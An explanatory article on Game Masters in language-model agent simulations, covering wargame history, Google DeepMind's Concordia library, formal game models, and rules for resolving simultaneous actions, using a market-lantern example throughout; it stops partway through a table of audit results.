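# Game Masters in simulations of AI agents: who decides what happens and what each agent sees

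## What is a Game Master in a simulation of agents?

A Game Master is the part of a simulation that decides what the participants' actions achieve and what each participant gets to see. The participants, called agents, each receive information about their situation and choose what to do next. Recent simulations usually use a language model to make that choice, which is a program trained on a huge amount of text to continue any text it receives. Researchers build such simulations to study elections, small businesses, quarrels over property and other social situations, and to compare AI systems. The name comes from tabletop role-playing games, where one player runs an imaginary world and each of the others plays a character in it.

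### Agents and what they attempt

A language model by itself only writes text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer adds code that specifies which character the model is writing for, stores a memory of what has happened to that character, and repeatedly prompts the model for what the character does next. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library for building such agents. Its agents are based on an idea from the organisation scholars James March and Johan Olsen, who held that people generally act as though they had asked themselves what sort of situation they are in, what sort of person they are, and what such a person would do there. A full record of a character's life would not fit into the model's input, so the code gives it only the memories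 relevant to the moment. The model then answers with a sentence such as "Alex makes breakfast".

That sentence describes an attempt. The cupboard may be empty, or a flatmate may have used the last egg a minute earlier, and the model that writes for Alex has no access to that information. Something outside the agent has to determine whether Alex eats. So the simulation needs a *world state*, meaning everything that is true at a given moment whether or not any agent knows it, and a step called *resolution*, which determines the results of *attempted actions*. A single decision within resolution is a *ruling*. The Game Master records the outcome in words as an *event statement*. Each agent then receives an *observation*, a piece of information about the new world state or the event, and the loop starts again.

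Each pass through the loop must determine what the attempted action achieves and what each agent learns of it. These are separate questions because an action's success doesn't determine who finds out about it. For example, a pickpocket may succeed without the victim noticing, or fail and have the whole street hear about it.

Suppose a stall in a covered market has one lantern left, priced at 8 coins. Ana has 10 coins and Ben has 9, and both want the lantern. Cleo is standing outside. At the same moment, the models behind Ana and Ben each write that their own character buys the lantern. Coins and lanterns are natural candidates for *grounded variables*, quantities that the simulation tracks explicitly and checks for validity, so that nobody spends money they lack. But both purchases would pass a check on money, since either buyer can pay. Something must still decide who gets the lantern, and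 then what Ana, Ben and Cleo each find out. They already know different things, since Ana knows what is in her own purse but may not know what is in Ben's. This difference in knowledge is an *information asymmetry*, and bargaining would look very different without it.

### From umpire to Game Master

People did this job long before software did. In early German wargames, as in chess, players moved their own pieces on a board that both sides could see. Georg Leopold von Reiswitz's wargame, which the Prussian army took up in 1812, put an umpire between the players and the board. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) describes two teams of officers in separate rooms giving written directions each turn to the umpire, usually a senior officer, who could forbid unrealistic moves. In 1824 Reiswitz's son added dice and tables that converted each throw into a battle result based on the troops, range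 and terrain.

In an interview in Chen's *Shall We Play a Game*, Jon Peterson, a historian of wargames, describes the 1824 version from the player's point of view. The player writes an order for a messenger to carry, the umpire rolls dice out of sight, and the player receives only a written report from the field, perhaps that everyone died in the attempt. In *Strategos in the Twin Cities* (2013), a post on his blog Playing at the World, Peterson adds that a player would notice no difference if the umpire secretly commanded the enemy as well, since every move and every piece of news passed through the umpire. Peterson treats the indispensable umpire as the achievement of the 1824 game, though Schuurman finds one already in 1812. An agent in a simulation with a Game Master is in much the same position as the player, because it meets the other agents only as text in its observations.

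People disagreed early on about how far rules should bind the umpire. In 1876 another Prussian officer, Julius von Verdy du Vernois, proposed a game without dice, tables or detailed rules, in which the umpire ruled as he saw fit.

The referee's role reached role-playing games through Charles Totten's *Strategos* (1880), an American training game. Dave Wesely, a hobbyist in the Twin Cities of Minnesota, cut its two volumes down to 24 pages in 1970 and kept the referee. The idea then passed to Dave Arneson's fantasy campaign Blackmoor and on to *Dungeons & Dragons* (1974). In *Playing at the World*, Peterson writes that the referee made possible a game in which "anything can be attempted". A *Dungeons & Dragons* player may propose to chop down a forest and build an enormous wicker statue, and the referee has to decide whether this is feasible. Peterson contrasts this with a card game such as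 *Magic: The Gathering*, which needs no referee because a player who holds a Forest card can only play cards.

In Dungeons & Dragons, the Game Master is called the Dungeon Master. The current rules, in D&D Beyond's *The Basics*, describe play as a cycle of three steps. The Dungeon Master describes the situation, the players say what their characters want to do, and the Dungeon Master resolves those actions and describes what happens, which usually leads back to the first step. The Dungeon Master also decides how much to tell the players and when, within the limits of what their characters could know and perceive. One person therefore decides both what happens and what each player learns, the same two things that must be decided in a simulation of agents.

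Agent-based modelling, which simulates a society from the behaviour of its individual members, is also decades old. For most of that time, programmers wrote the agents' behaviour as fairly abstract rules, so they could work out beforehand how to handle each possible move. In *generative* agent-based modelling, language models play the agents, which can attempt anything they can put into words. Referees were first needed for this same situation, and Vezhnevets and colleagues borrowed both the role and its name.

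*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same library, defines the role more precisely. The Game Master is responsible for every part of the story that the players' voluntary actions do not directly determine. This includes the weather, passers-by and the keeper of the lantern stall, who is not an agent. The Game Master combines ordinary code with calls to a language model, and a designer can let it invent freely or constrain it tightly with hard-coded limits. A separate piece of code, the *simulation engine*, sets whether agents act in turn, simultaneously or at any time. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) presents a web application for setting up such simulations without writing code.

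### The formal picture

Game theory has a compact description of the loop, the *partially observable stochastic game*. It is a standard framework for several agents who make decisions over time, and *SOM* (2026) applies it to language-model agents that try to anticipate their opponents. Its main parts are these:

- a world state *s*;
- an action aᵢ for each agent *i*, and the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), which collects the actions of all *n* agents;
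- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the next world state is s′;
- for each agent *i* an observation rule Oᵢ(oᵢ | s, a, s′), which gives the probability that this agent receives the observation oᵢ.

The full definition also gives each agent a reward to maximise. We can ignore the reward here because Concordia's agents act in character and do not maximise anything.

In the market, *s* contains Ana's 10 coins, Ben's 9, one lantern priced at 8 coins, and Cleo's location outside. Each agent chooses its action based on its own history of observations and actions, never on *s* itself. The rule T then draws the next state, and the three observation rules turn what happened into a separate message for each agent.

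T has to take the whole joint action, because what Ana's attempt achieves depends on what Ben attempts in the same step. If Ana and Ben had separate transition rules, each looking at one purchase, the same lantern could be sold twice. Each agent does need its own observation rule, since otherwise everybody would know the same things. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the environment determines what goes into each observation, which may or may not include the other agents' actions. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) also divides each observation into a private part and a public one. Public information reaches everyone, and everyone can see that the others have it too. What Ben sees when he peeks into his purse is private, while a stallholder's shout of "last one!" to a crowd is public among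 those within earshot.

A Game Master, in these terms, is whatever supplies T and the observation rules, while the agents supply the actions. Kovařík and colleagues describe chance, such as a dice roll, as an extra player who chooses in a fixed and publicly known way, and they point out that one can always merge this player's moves into T. The stallholder's moves can be merged into T in a similar way.

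The formal game is an imperfect fit for these simulations. In it, each player learns which actions are legal in the current state and selects one. Nobody can list the legal actions of an agent that writes free English, so the Game Master must also rule on whether an action is legal. The formal game also includes T in its definition. When a language model acts as Game Master, the probabilities are only implicit in the model and its instructions, and an experimenter who wants to estimate them has to run the same situation many times and count the outcomes. Some designs make T more explicit. *Economic World Model* (2026) applies the same cycle of private observation, joint action and new state to governments, households, firms and banks, and uses a dedicated model of economic transitions to produce the next state.

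Every simulation of several agents, even one without a Game Master, has a transition rule and observation rules. In *decentralised interaction*, the agents affect one another directly or through fixed technical rules, and no component judges their actions case by case. For example, a chat server delivers each message to everyone in the channel, but whether the message persuades anyone depends on the agents who read it.

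### Planners and judges

Two other components can look like a Game Master because they also oversee the agents and see more than any of them. One is a central planner, which chooses the agents' actions. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (Li, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on household tasks for two simulated robots. In the centralised condition, a single language model had complete information about both robots and chose their actions. In the decentralised condition, each robot had its own language model. In both conditions, the simulator, which was ordinary software rather than a language model, determined what the actions achieved. When one model instructed its robot to pick up a sushi mat, the simulator returned a failure because the robot was not close enough, so the model sent the robot to the kitchen counter first.

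The difference affects what an experiment can find out. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, considers agents who all share one goal. Treating such a group as a single decision-maker that picks joint actions doesn't change the best attainable result, but it loses which of several equally good joint actions each agent would have aimed for alone. Suppose Ana and Ben were a couple who only wanted one of them to come home with the lantern. A planner would send one of them to the stall. Left to themselves, they might both go, or each might wait for the other. An experimenter who wants to see whether they coordinate has to leave the choice with them.

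A Game Master can mistakenly take over an agent's planning. If Ben tries to buy the lantern and the Game Master responds that he loses his nerve and walks away, it has chosen a different action for him instead of ruling on the one he attempted. Vezhnevets and colleagues rule this out in principle by leaving voluntary actions to the players, but a language model that tends to produce stories may not always follow that rule.

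The other role that resembles a Game Master is a judge that scores the record of a finished run, for example on how well the agents cooperated. Nothing the agents saw or did depended on that score, so if it is wrong, the experimenter can discard it and have the same record scored again. A Game Master's ruling becomes part of the world state and affects what the agents observe and do next. A bad ruling in the second step can therefore change everything from the third step on, and correcting it means running the simulation again from that point. The Prussian umpires did both jobs. They ruled during the game and afterwards led a discussion of the players' decisions, in which Verdy's umpire also had to give reasons for his own.

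## How does an attempted action become an event?

Concordia, a Google DeepMind library, turns an agent's sentence into an event through a series of function calls and language-model prompts, which Vezhnevets and colleagues described in a 2023 paper. Later versions have rearranged the code, but an agent still proposes an action in words and the Game Master still writes down the outcome.

The paper gives the Game Master four responsibilities: keeping the state of the world consistent, telling the agents what they can observe of it, deciding how their actions affect the world and one another, and settling conflicts between actions. To set aside conflicts, which need at least two agents, suppose that Ben has stayed at home. Ana is at the lantern stall with 10 coins, the last lantern costs 8, and Cleo is outside the market.

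At every step the Game Master has to answer four questions:

| Question | Answer when Ana buys the lantern |
|---|---|
| What is the state of the world? | Ana is at the stall with 10 coins. The stall has one lantern, priced at 8. |
| What event results from the agent's attempt? | Ana pays 8 coins and takes the lantern. |
| What do the agents observe of the event? | Ana learns that she has the lantern. Cleo learns nothing. |
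| What does the event do to the grounded variables? | Ana's coins fall from 10 to 2, and the stall's lanterns from 1 to 0. |

### Memory, variables and components

The Game Master stores the world state in its memory and in the grounded variables. Its memory is a collection of English sentences that includes the event statements so far. As with an agent's memory, the code retrieves only the sentences that seem relevant to the moment. For example, the memory might contain "Ana arrived at the market soaked through", while a variable stores the number of coins she has, 10.

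An experimenter could also keep Ana's coin count in memory, as the sentence "Ana has 10 coins". This would probably work for one purchase. After twenty purchases, the model would have to work out her balance from many old sentences, some of which the code might fail to retrieve.

Vezhnevets and colleagues consider grounding such variables the Game Master's most important responsibility, and they leave the choice of variables to each experiment's designer. A simulated small business needs variables for money and goods, an election needs one for votes, and a lobster fishery needs one for the number of lobsters left.

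*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) simulates six agents who trade wood, stone and iron, build houses from them, and sell one another houses or building skill. Dizaji added a component to Concordia that tracks every agent's possessions, skill, houses, votes and taxes together. The Game Master also sets the taxes, aiming for either high productivity or equality, and under one of the three systems of government it chooses which resources the tax money supports. It therefore makes a government's decisions as well as ruling on what the agents attempt. This works for studying how agents respond to a government, but a study of how governments behave would have to make the government an agent.

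A *component* is a piece of code that handles one aspect of the situation and returns a short text about it, which the paper calls the component's *state*. Both agents and the Game Master have components. One of an agent's components might return "Alice is vegetarian", and another might count the calories a character has eaten and return a sentence about hunger. The Game Master's components describe the world, such as where everybody is or who owns what. A component for Ana's purse can store the number 10 in Python, but its state is the sentence "Ana has 10 coins", because the language model can only use the number as text.

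### The sampling equations

The 2023 paper describes one step with four equations. In each, *p* is the language model, and ~ means that the item on the left is drawn at random according to the probabilities on the right. Each *f* is a formatting function, which arranges its inputs into a prompt. The simplest one joins the component states end to end.

- **The action:** aₜ ~ p(· | fᵃ(zₜ)). Here zₜ is the collection of states of the agent's own components at time *t*. For Ana these might cover who she is, what she plans to do today and what she has just observed. The model continues this text with her attempted action aₜ.
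- **The event statement:** eₜ ~ p(· | fᵉ(zₜ), aₜ). The letter z now stands for the states of the Game Master's components, such as the purse and the stall. The model receives these together with Ana's attempt and writes what happened.
- **The component update:** zⁱₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | fⁱ(zₜ, mₜ)). The code adds the event statement to the Game Master's memory mₜ, and each component *i* then gets a new state based on the memory and the old states. Agents update their components by the same equation.
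- **The observation:** oⁱₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | fᵒ(zₜ₊₁)). In this equation *i* stands for an agent, and oⁱₜ₊₁ is what that agent finds out. If the Game Master judges that an agent did not notice the event, it sends nothing.

The observation depends on zₜ₊₁, the updated states. If it depended on zₜ, Ana would get the lantern but observe that she still had 10 coins.

For some updates, the "draw" has only one possible result. When ordinary code handles the purse, 10 − 8 always gives 2. But when a language model writes the event statement, the same attempt in the same situation can produce different events in two runs.

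In the terms of a partially observable stochastic game, the event statement and the component updates together serve as the transition rule T, and the last equation serves as the observation rules. But T takes the joint action of all the agents, whereas the event equation takes a single action aₜ. The 2023 Game Master writes a separate event statement for each attempt by each agent, which causes no difficulty while Ana shops alone.

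### One purchase, call by call

The paper's appendix gives the order in which the code runs. Applied to Ana's purchase, with the sentences made up for the example, it looks like this:

1. The Game Master updates all its components.
2. Each component returns the part of its state that Ana may know, and the Game Master sends her the result as an observation. She is at the stall, she has 10 coins, and the lantern costs 8.
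3. The Game Master asks Ana's agent for an action. The model behind her writes: "Ana buys the lantern for 8 coins."
4. The Game Master passes this sentence to its components before it rules on anything. The purse component compares the price with the balance and finds that 8 is no more than 10.
5. Each component returns its full state. Together these texts are the context for the ruling.
6. The language model works through a chain of prompts, each building on the answers before it, and ends with the event statement: "Ana pays the stallholder 8 coins and takes the lantern."
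7. The components receive the event statement and update. Ana's balance falls from 10 to 2, her lanterns go from 0 to 1, and the stall's go from 1 to 0. At this point a component can also send an observation to any other agent who noticed the event or felt its effects.
8. Each component gets the chance to end the simulation. If none does, the next agent has its turn.

Calls 4 and 7 are separate because an attempt is different from an event. In the paper's example, the components receive "Bob calls Alice" before the ruling and "Bob called Alice, but she didn't respond" after it. A component that treated the first sentence as a fact would record a conversation that never took place.

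Where the price check runs matters for a similar reason. The paper says only that the Game Master would track gains and losses and "perhaps" stop agents from overspending, so the designer has to decide where to put the check. If it ran only at call 7 and Ana couldn't pay, the event statement would already have given her the lantern. The memory would then record the lantern as hers, but the variables would not. If the check runs at call 4, its result can go into the context for the ruling.

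### An attempt that fails

Ana again starts with 10 coins in her purse. This time she worries that somebody will turn up and outbid her, so the model controlling her writes: "Ana offers the stallholder 12 coins for the lantern."

The purse component compares 12 with 10, finds the payment invalid, and adds the sentence "Ana cannot pay 12 coins, because she has 10" to its state. The language model receives that text and writes the event statement: "Ana offers 12 coins, but she has only 10 and the sale falls through." Her balance stays at 10 and the lantern stays on the stall. In Concordia, the Game Master tells an agent when its action was invalid, so Ana observes the failure and can offer 8 on her next turn.

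If *m* is the balance and *c* the payment, the purchase goes through only when c ≤ m, and the new balance is m − c. A careful designer would also ground the stallholder's till, so the code could check that the coins leaving the purse equal the coins entering the till.

Code can determine whether the payment is valid, but several events are compatible with a refusal. The stallholder might laugh, or point out that the lantern costs only 8 anyway. A more helpful language model might write that Ana pays 8 and takes the lantern home. That event passes the check on money, and a reader of the log might not notice anything wrong. But Ana offered 12, so the Game Master has replaced her offer with a more sensible one, and a researcher counting bidding mistakes would miss hers.

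The wording of the refusal can also matter, because the agent's model continues the text it receives. "Invalid action: insufficient funds" draws the agent's attention to the software, while "the stallholder counts your coins and shakes his head" keeps it on the market, so the two messages may well lead to different next actions.

### What to put into code and what to leave to a model

Since a Game Master can combine code with a language model, the designer has to choose between them for each part of the simulation. A language model can handle actions nobody planned for. Ana might offer to sweep the stall for a week in exchange for the lantern. A simulation that ran only on code for checking prices would have to reject the offer or crash, but a language model can write a plausible answer from the stallholder. Using a language model also saves a lot of programming. In their 2025 paper, Vezhnevets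 and colleagues suggest coding only the mechanics that are critical to the research question and letting the Game Master make up the rest. In a study of bargaining, that would mean writing code for the coins and lanterns but probably not for the weather.

Code gives the same output for the same input, and a programmer can inspect and test the rule. It also lets researchers use existing models. For example, a set of differential equations can determine how a fish population recovers, as long as a component puts the result into words for the Game Master.

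Simulated phones show how much of this process code can handle. In an example simulation from the 2023 release, Alice wants to arrange a meeting with Bob through a calendar app. The app is a small Python program with a function for adding meetings. A component of the main Game Master checks every event statement. When one involves a phone, the component starts a second Game Master just for that phone, and the library automatically generates an English description of what the app can do. A language model still has to choose the right function for "Alice puts the meeting in her calendar". But once the function runs, the meeting is stored in the calendar, so no later statement is needed to establish whether it was added.

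The paper also uses this kind of nesting to simulate some events in finer detail than others. In a simulated fishing village, the main Game Master might advance time in one-hour steps. When somebody goes fishing, a component could hand control to another Game Master that uses shorter steps, plays out the trip and then passes its memories back.

The weak point of a grounded variable is converting text into numbers. A purse component can subtract 8 from 10 without error, but the amount spent must first be extracted from the description of the event. This is easy for "Ana pays the stallholder 8 coins" and harder for "Ana empties her purse onto the counter and tells him to keep the change". In Concordia's component for possessions, a language model extracts the amount, and if it makes a mistake, the new balance will be wrong even though the subtraction is correct.

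Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), a copy of the library's release notes, shows the developers working on this step. In June 2024 they improved the prompt that calculates changes in possessions. In September they added an option that stops the possessions component from ever increasing what an agent owns. This would prevent goods from appearing out of nowhere, but it wouldn't work for the market, where Ana's lanterns have to go from 0 to 1. In October they fixed a crash that occurred whenever an attempted action contained a colon followed by a space. Before the fix, an agent that wrote "Ana says: I'll take it" could crash the component that recorded her purchases.

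Another change from September 2024 reworded the Game Master's prompt so that the Game Master would equivocate less often. The notes give no example, but an equivocal ruling is presumably something like "Ana haggles over the lantern and the stallholder seems interested". This doesn't establish whether she has bought the lantern, so the purse component has no definite amount to subtract.

In version 2.1.0, from August 2025, the developers moved some of this work into code. They added a marketplace component that handles trades between buyers and sellers. They also used simple text editing in place of some language-model calls that prepared and delivered observations. The release notes don't measure how often things went wrong before, so they can't show how much more reliable the newer versions are. But trades and message delivery follow clear rules, so a language model adds little to them and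 can introduce errors.

When a ruling is wrong, the division into components helps to find out why. For agents, the 2023 paper proposes reading the component states that went into the prompt and checking whether the action was reasonable given that text. If it was unreasonable, the fault is in the language model, and if it was reasonable, the fault is in the components. The same test works for the Game Master because Vezhnevets and colleagues built it in much the same way. Suppose Ana leaves with the lantern and still has 10 coins. If the component's text listed the lantern at 8 coins and the event statement gave it to her for free, the error is in the model's ruling. If the text listed the lantern as free, the ruling was reasonable and the error is in the stall component.

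### The Game Master as an entity

In the 2023 version, the Game Master was a special type of program that ran the whole loop, advancing the clock and calling on each agent in turn. Version 2.0, from July 2025, moved the loop into the simulation engine. Ecosyste.ms' *Concordia*, a copy of the library's own introduction, says the engine requests actions from agents and then passes them to the Game Master to resolve. The Game Master and the agents are now all *entities*, which are named containers for components. What an entity does depends entirely on the components the designer puts into it. Clocks are now optional, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0*.

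Every entity responds to the same two main calls. *Observe* gives it information, and *act* requests an output. When the engine calls *act*, the entity's *context components* each contribute some text, and a single *acting component* combines the text and returns one action. The context components then get another call so they can react to the result.

Ana's action is an attempt to buy the lantern, and the Game Master's action is the ruling on that attempt. The Game Master's context components supply the price and the balance, its acting component returns the event statement, and the purse component can then subtract the 8 coins. The 2023 paper had already noted that the equations for an agent's action and a component's update are not fundamentally different, and that an agent's output counts as an action only because the Game Master interprets it as one. The redesign extends this idea to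 the Game Master.

A designer can therefore replace one part and keep the others. For example, an experimenter who suspects that rulings are too lenient could replace the Game Master's acting component and leave the market, the purse and the agents unchanged. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe a division of labour in which an engineer writes and tests components and a designer assembles them, often without writing code. To make assembly easier, the library offers *prefabs*, ready-made sets of components that a designer can copy and adjust.

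A drawback is that "a Concordia Game Master" no longer refers to anything very specific. It may narrate events with hardly any rules or look up payoffs in a table. Two studies that use one may resolve their agents' actions in completely different ways, so a reader needs to know which components each study used.

### A builder without code

The United Nations University's builder lets users who don't program make these choices by filling in a form. The university's *Democratizing Generative Agent-Based Simulation for Sustainable Development Goals* estimates that a simple Concordia scenario with four agents otherwise takes about 350 lines of Python, and that complex ones take thousands. In the builder, the user writes a premise, adds agents with goals and memories, and picks one of about fifteen types of Game Master, including one for markets, one for interviews and one for games with fixed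 payoffs.

The form also lets the user choose a separate language model for the Game Master, with its own temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. In the equations, the *p* that generates Ana's attempt and the *p* that generates the event statement can therefore be different models. An experimenter could lower the Game Master's temperature to make its rulings more consistent while keeping the agents varied, or change its model to test whether a result still holds.

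One of the builder's templates is a farmers' market in which three agents choose between BUY, SELL and HOLD. Fixed choices make resolution much easier because nobody has to interpret a free-text description of an action. They also prevent agents from improvising, for example by offering to sweep the stall. The builder's general tool for restricting actions adds the list of permitted actions to the premise, which all the agents receive. According to United Nations University's documentation, agents must choose from this list, but the list is an instruction in a prompt, which a language model can fail to follow.

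While a simulation runs, the builder displays a log that shows the stages of resolution. Some lines contain "putative events", which are attempted actions that have not yet been ruled on. Others begin with "The resolved event was". Another line is "Would they do it?", which seems to come from a check on whether an event makes another agent do something it would not choose to do. Concordia has had a step named *AccountForAgencyOfOthers* since at least September 2024. Such a check would catch a ruling in which Ana buys the lantern and Cleo, who never said anything of the kind, comes in to congratulate her.

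Users of the builder can define "grounded variables" such as morale, budget or health, and after a run the builder can have a language model read the log and reconstruct how each one changed. This is useful for a quantity like morale, which no simple rule could calculate. But a value reconstructed after the run cannot have stopped a payment during it. If Ana had 10 coins and spent 12 on the lantern in the third step, the reconstruction might show a balance of −2, or the model might give a balance that hides the mistake, but either way she would have had the lantern since that step. Only a variable that the simulation checks before the ruling can keep the events consistent. A researcher who uses the builder to study money should therefore find out whether a given figure was checked during the run or reconstructed afterwards.

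The builder runs on Concordia 2.4.0 with "two small Game Master patches", according to United Nations University's announcement, which doesn't explain what they fixed. The announcement says the builder automatically installs a separate public copy of the exact code behind the published results, patches included. Anyone who wants to repeat those results should use that copy instead of the ordinary 2.4.0 release, because even a small change to the Game Master can change which attempts succeed.

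## What happens when several agents act at once?

Ben now joins Ana at the lantern stall with his 9 coins, and both try to buy the last lantern for 8 coins in the same step. Either purchase would be valid alone, but both together would require two lanterns.

Code that checks each attempt against the state at the start of the step will miss this conflict, because it counts the same lantern as available both times. With *k* buyers and *q* lanterns, each attempt is valid by itself if q ≥ 1, but they can all succeed only if k ≤ q. So the Game Master has to check the attempts together, and if they can't all succeed, it needs a rule for choosing between the buyers. The attempts give no reason to prefer either buyer, since both offer the asking price.

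Four simple rules lead to these results:

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential commitment | The code carries out one attempt and updates the state before it checks the next. | If Ana's attempt comes first, she has the lantern and 2 coins, and Ben keeps his 9. If Ben's comes first, he has the lantern and 1 coin, and Ana keeps her 10. |
| Joint rejection | Everyone who wants the contested item fails. | The lantern stays on the stall. Ana has 10 coins and Ben has 9. |
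| Fixed priority | A permanent ranking decides, such as alphabetical order. | Ana gets the lantern, and she will win every later contest with Ben too. |
| Random draw | Each buyer gets a random ticket, and the lowest number wins. | Each has a 50% chance of the lantern. |

Sequential commitment can unintentionally become fixed priority. If the code always processes agents in the order the designer listed them and Ana is listed first, she wins every conflict, and the write-up may never mention that the agents were ranked.

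A language model might improvise something else, such as an auction that Ana wins with her 10 coins. A real stallholder could well hold an auction, but neither agent offered more than 8 coins, so ruling that Ana pays 10 would make a decision for her. The Game Master could instead have the stallholder announce an auction and let both agents bid in the next step.

### Attempts and the environment's response

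Programmers faced this problem long before language models. In many older simulations, an agent's action directly changed the shared state, so an agent that decided to open a door opened it. *The IRM4S Model* (Michel, 2007) describes the problems with this design. The program validates actions one by one, which makes it hard to model simultaneous ones. Each agent also determines the result of its own action, although it can't know what the others are doing at that moment. One agent can even commit another to something it never chose, as in some simulations of animal reproduction, where only the animal that initiates the mating makes a decision.

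Jacques Ferber and Jean-Pierre Müller proposed a solution in 1996, the *influence–reaction model*. An agent produces an *influence*, such as trying to open a door, which changes nothing by itself. The environment then computes a single *reaction* to all the influences together. Michel's version adds an explicit time variable and has two equations:

- γ′(t) = Influence(σ(t), γ(t))
- ⟨σ(t + dt), γ(t + dt)⟩ = Reaction(σ(t), γ′(t))

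Here σ is the state of the environment, and γ contains the influences already at work, such as a ball's motion. The Influence function combines these influences with everything the agents now attempt and the environment's own processes to form the set γ′. The Reaction function turns γ′ into the next state. In the market, γ′ contains both purchases, so the reaction can account for the conflict. A set has no order, so it doesn't matter whose attempt the program received first.

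In Michel's first example, two robots kick a ball at the same moment, one with force (1, 1) and the other with (−1, 1). The reaction adds the forces, so the ball moves by (0, 2), straight ahead, which neither robot aimed for. Friction then slows it to (0, 1.5). The result depends on both kicks, even though they don't conflict. Similarly, if Ana and Ben together lift a table too heavy for either to lift alone, a Game Master that judged each attempt separately would record two failures.

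In another example, predators hunt prey on a grid. When two predators try to eat the same animal, the one with more energy gets it. A new prey animal is born only if two animals each try to reproduce with the other. A sale could likewise require one agent to try to sell and the other to try to buy.

Michel chose the "more energy wins" rule for that example. The model separates attempts from outcomes and leaves the modeller to define the reaction, because movement, speech and reproduction need different rules. The Game Master therefore gets the information needed to settle the contest for the lantern, but the model doesn't determine who wins.

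### How an order gets in unnoticed

*PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a software library for agents that learn by trial and error, points out that code which treats actions as simultaneous usually still processes them one at a time. In its example, Alice and Bob both step towards the same free square, and Alice gets it because she comes first in the list. By the time the code processes Bob's move, the observation he based it on is out of date. Programmers call this dependence on the internal order of processing a *race condition*.

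Terry and colleagues found such a bug, which had gone unnoticed for years, in a popular version of Cleanup, a game in which agents clean a river with beams. A beam stops at the first dirty tile it hits. When two agents moved to the same space, the code chose at random which one got it, but it always fired the beams in the order the agents were listed. In one arrangement, agent 1 cleaned the near tile, and agent 2's beam then passed over it and cleaned the far one. When the two agents' numbers were swapped and nothing else changed, the far tile stayed dirty.

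The order in which the agents and their surroundings act can also matter. In a game called Pursuit, the animals that the agents were trying to surround moved at random before the code checked for captures, so the agents could surround an animal and get no reward. Terry and colleagues removed this randomness from the reward by swapping two lines of code. Agents trained after the change earned 22% more reward on average with one learning method and 16% more with another.

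They recommend letting agents act in sequence and giving each a new observation before its turn. Ben would then find the stall empty and could ask about candles instead. This removes outdated observations, but Ana still wins by going first, and Ben now learns what she did before he chooses, which would ruin a study of sealed bids. The designer can hold back Ana's action until Ben has chosen, but then the Game Master receives both attempts together and again needs a rule for conflicts.

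### Sequential, simultaneous and asynchronous engines

In Concordia, the simulation engine controls this timing. Vezhnevets and colleagues originally offered two modes. The clock could advance between the agents' turns, or all the agents could act "quasisimultaneously", one after another within a single time step, in a random order that they compare to initiative in *Dungeons & Dragons*. A further option ran the turns in parallel, which was much faster but, by their own account, often led to inconsistencies. For example, two agents can both buy the last lantern if the stock is checked for both purchases before either one reduces it to zero.

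The library now has three engines. According to Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026), a sequential and a simultaneous engine arrived in July 2025 and an asynchronous one in March 2026. The uses in this table are those Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest:

| Engine | When agents choose | What Ben knows when he chooses | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One after another | That the lantern is gone, if Ana went first and he could see it | Dialogue |
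| Simultaneous | In the same step | That one lantern is left | Buy and sell orders in a market |
| Asynchronous | At any time | Depends on whether Ana's purchase has already gone through | Social media |

A simultaneous engine guarantees only that Ben chooses without knowing Ana's choice. *Minimal Local Simulation Foundations for LLM- and VLM-Driven Agents* (Hyodo, 2026) describes a small simulator that works this way. The agents exchange messages with their neighbours, then each chooses a move, and the code carries out the moves only when everyone has chosen. This gives all the agents a consistent view of the step, but the code still needs some way to process the moves.

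Running agents in parallel also creates ordinary software problems. The March 2026 release fixed concurrency bugs in the simultaneous engine. It also moved responsibility for thread safety from the asynchronous engine to the Game Master, which must now keep processes that run at the same time from corrupting the data they share. The library's forum component for social media already has this protection. A designer who moves a market onto the asynchronous engine should check that the purse and the stall have it too.

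Before an earlier fix, in February 2026, the memory discarded an action if it was identical to one from a previous round, so the Game Master could end up resolving old data. This matters particularly for joint rejection, since Ana may well write exactly the same sentence again after a failed purchase.

With an asynchronous engine, speed can decide the outcome. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market where AI assistants received proposals from competing businesses, and reports that every model it tested strongly favoured whichever proposal arrived first. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 100% of the time in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, in the condition with the most varied choices, took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The assistants were free to wait and compare offers. A business could therefore beat a better competitor just by replying sooner, and in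 a simulation a slow reply may only mean that the model's server was busy. Hyodo's single-agent simulator avoids this problem by not counting the model's computing time as simulated time.

### An audit of five rules

*Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares the four rules from the lantern example and a fifth, rotating priority, which shifts the ranking at every step. The agents moved on a grid where no two could share a cell. An agent could enter an occupied cell only if the occupant was leaving. Two agents could not swap cells, and agents in a ring could not all move into the next one's cell at once.

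The first test checked whether the order in which attempts reach the code affects the outcome. The researchers tried all 720 possible orders of six attempts in eight situations under five rules, for a total of 28,800 trials. Under joint rejection and the three priority rules, the order never changed the final positions, provided the rankings or tickets stayed the same. Sequential commitment produced four different outcomes when agents competed for a cell and six when they moved forward in a line. All of these outcomes were legal, but which one occurred depended on the processing order, which is irrelevant to the simulated world.

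The second test measured whether agents got anywhere. It consisted of 2,160 episodes of 24 steps, covering three tasks, three group sizes and two layouts. Agents had to pass through a doorway, move in a line, or visit a shared central cell and return home. In the standard layout with the largest groups, the results were:

| Rule | Doorway: agents who finished | Doorway: agents who failed at least 8 times in a row | Line: average steps to finish | Central cell: agents who finished |
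|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rejection | 31.25% | 68.75% | 3.167 | 0% |
| Sequential | 89.58% | 4.17% | 5.208 | 100% |
| Fixed priority | 91.67% | 7.64% | 3.167 | 100% |
| Random tickets | 90.28% | 6.94% | 3.167 | 100% |
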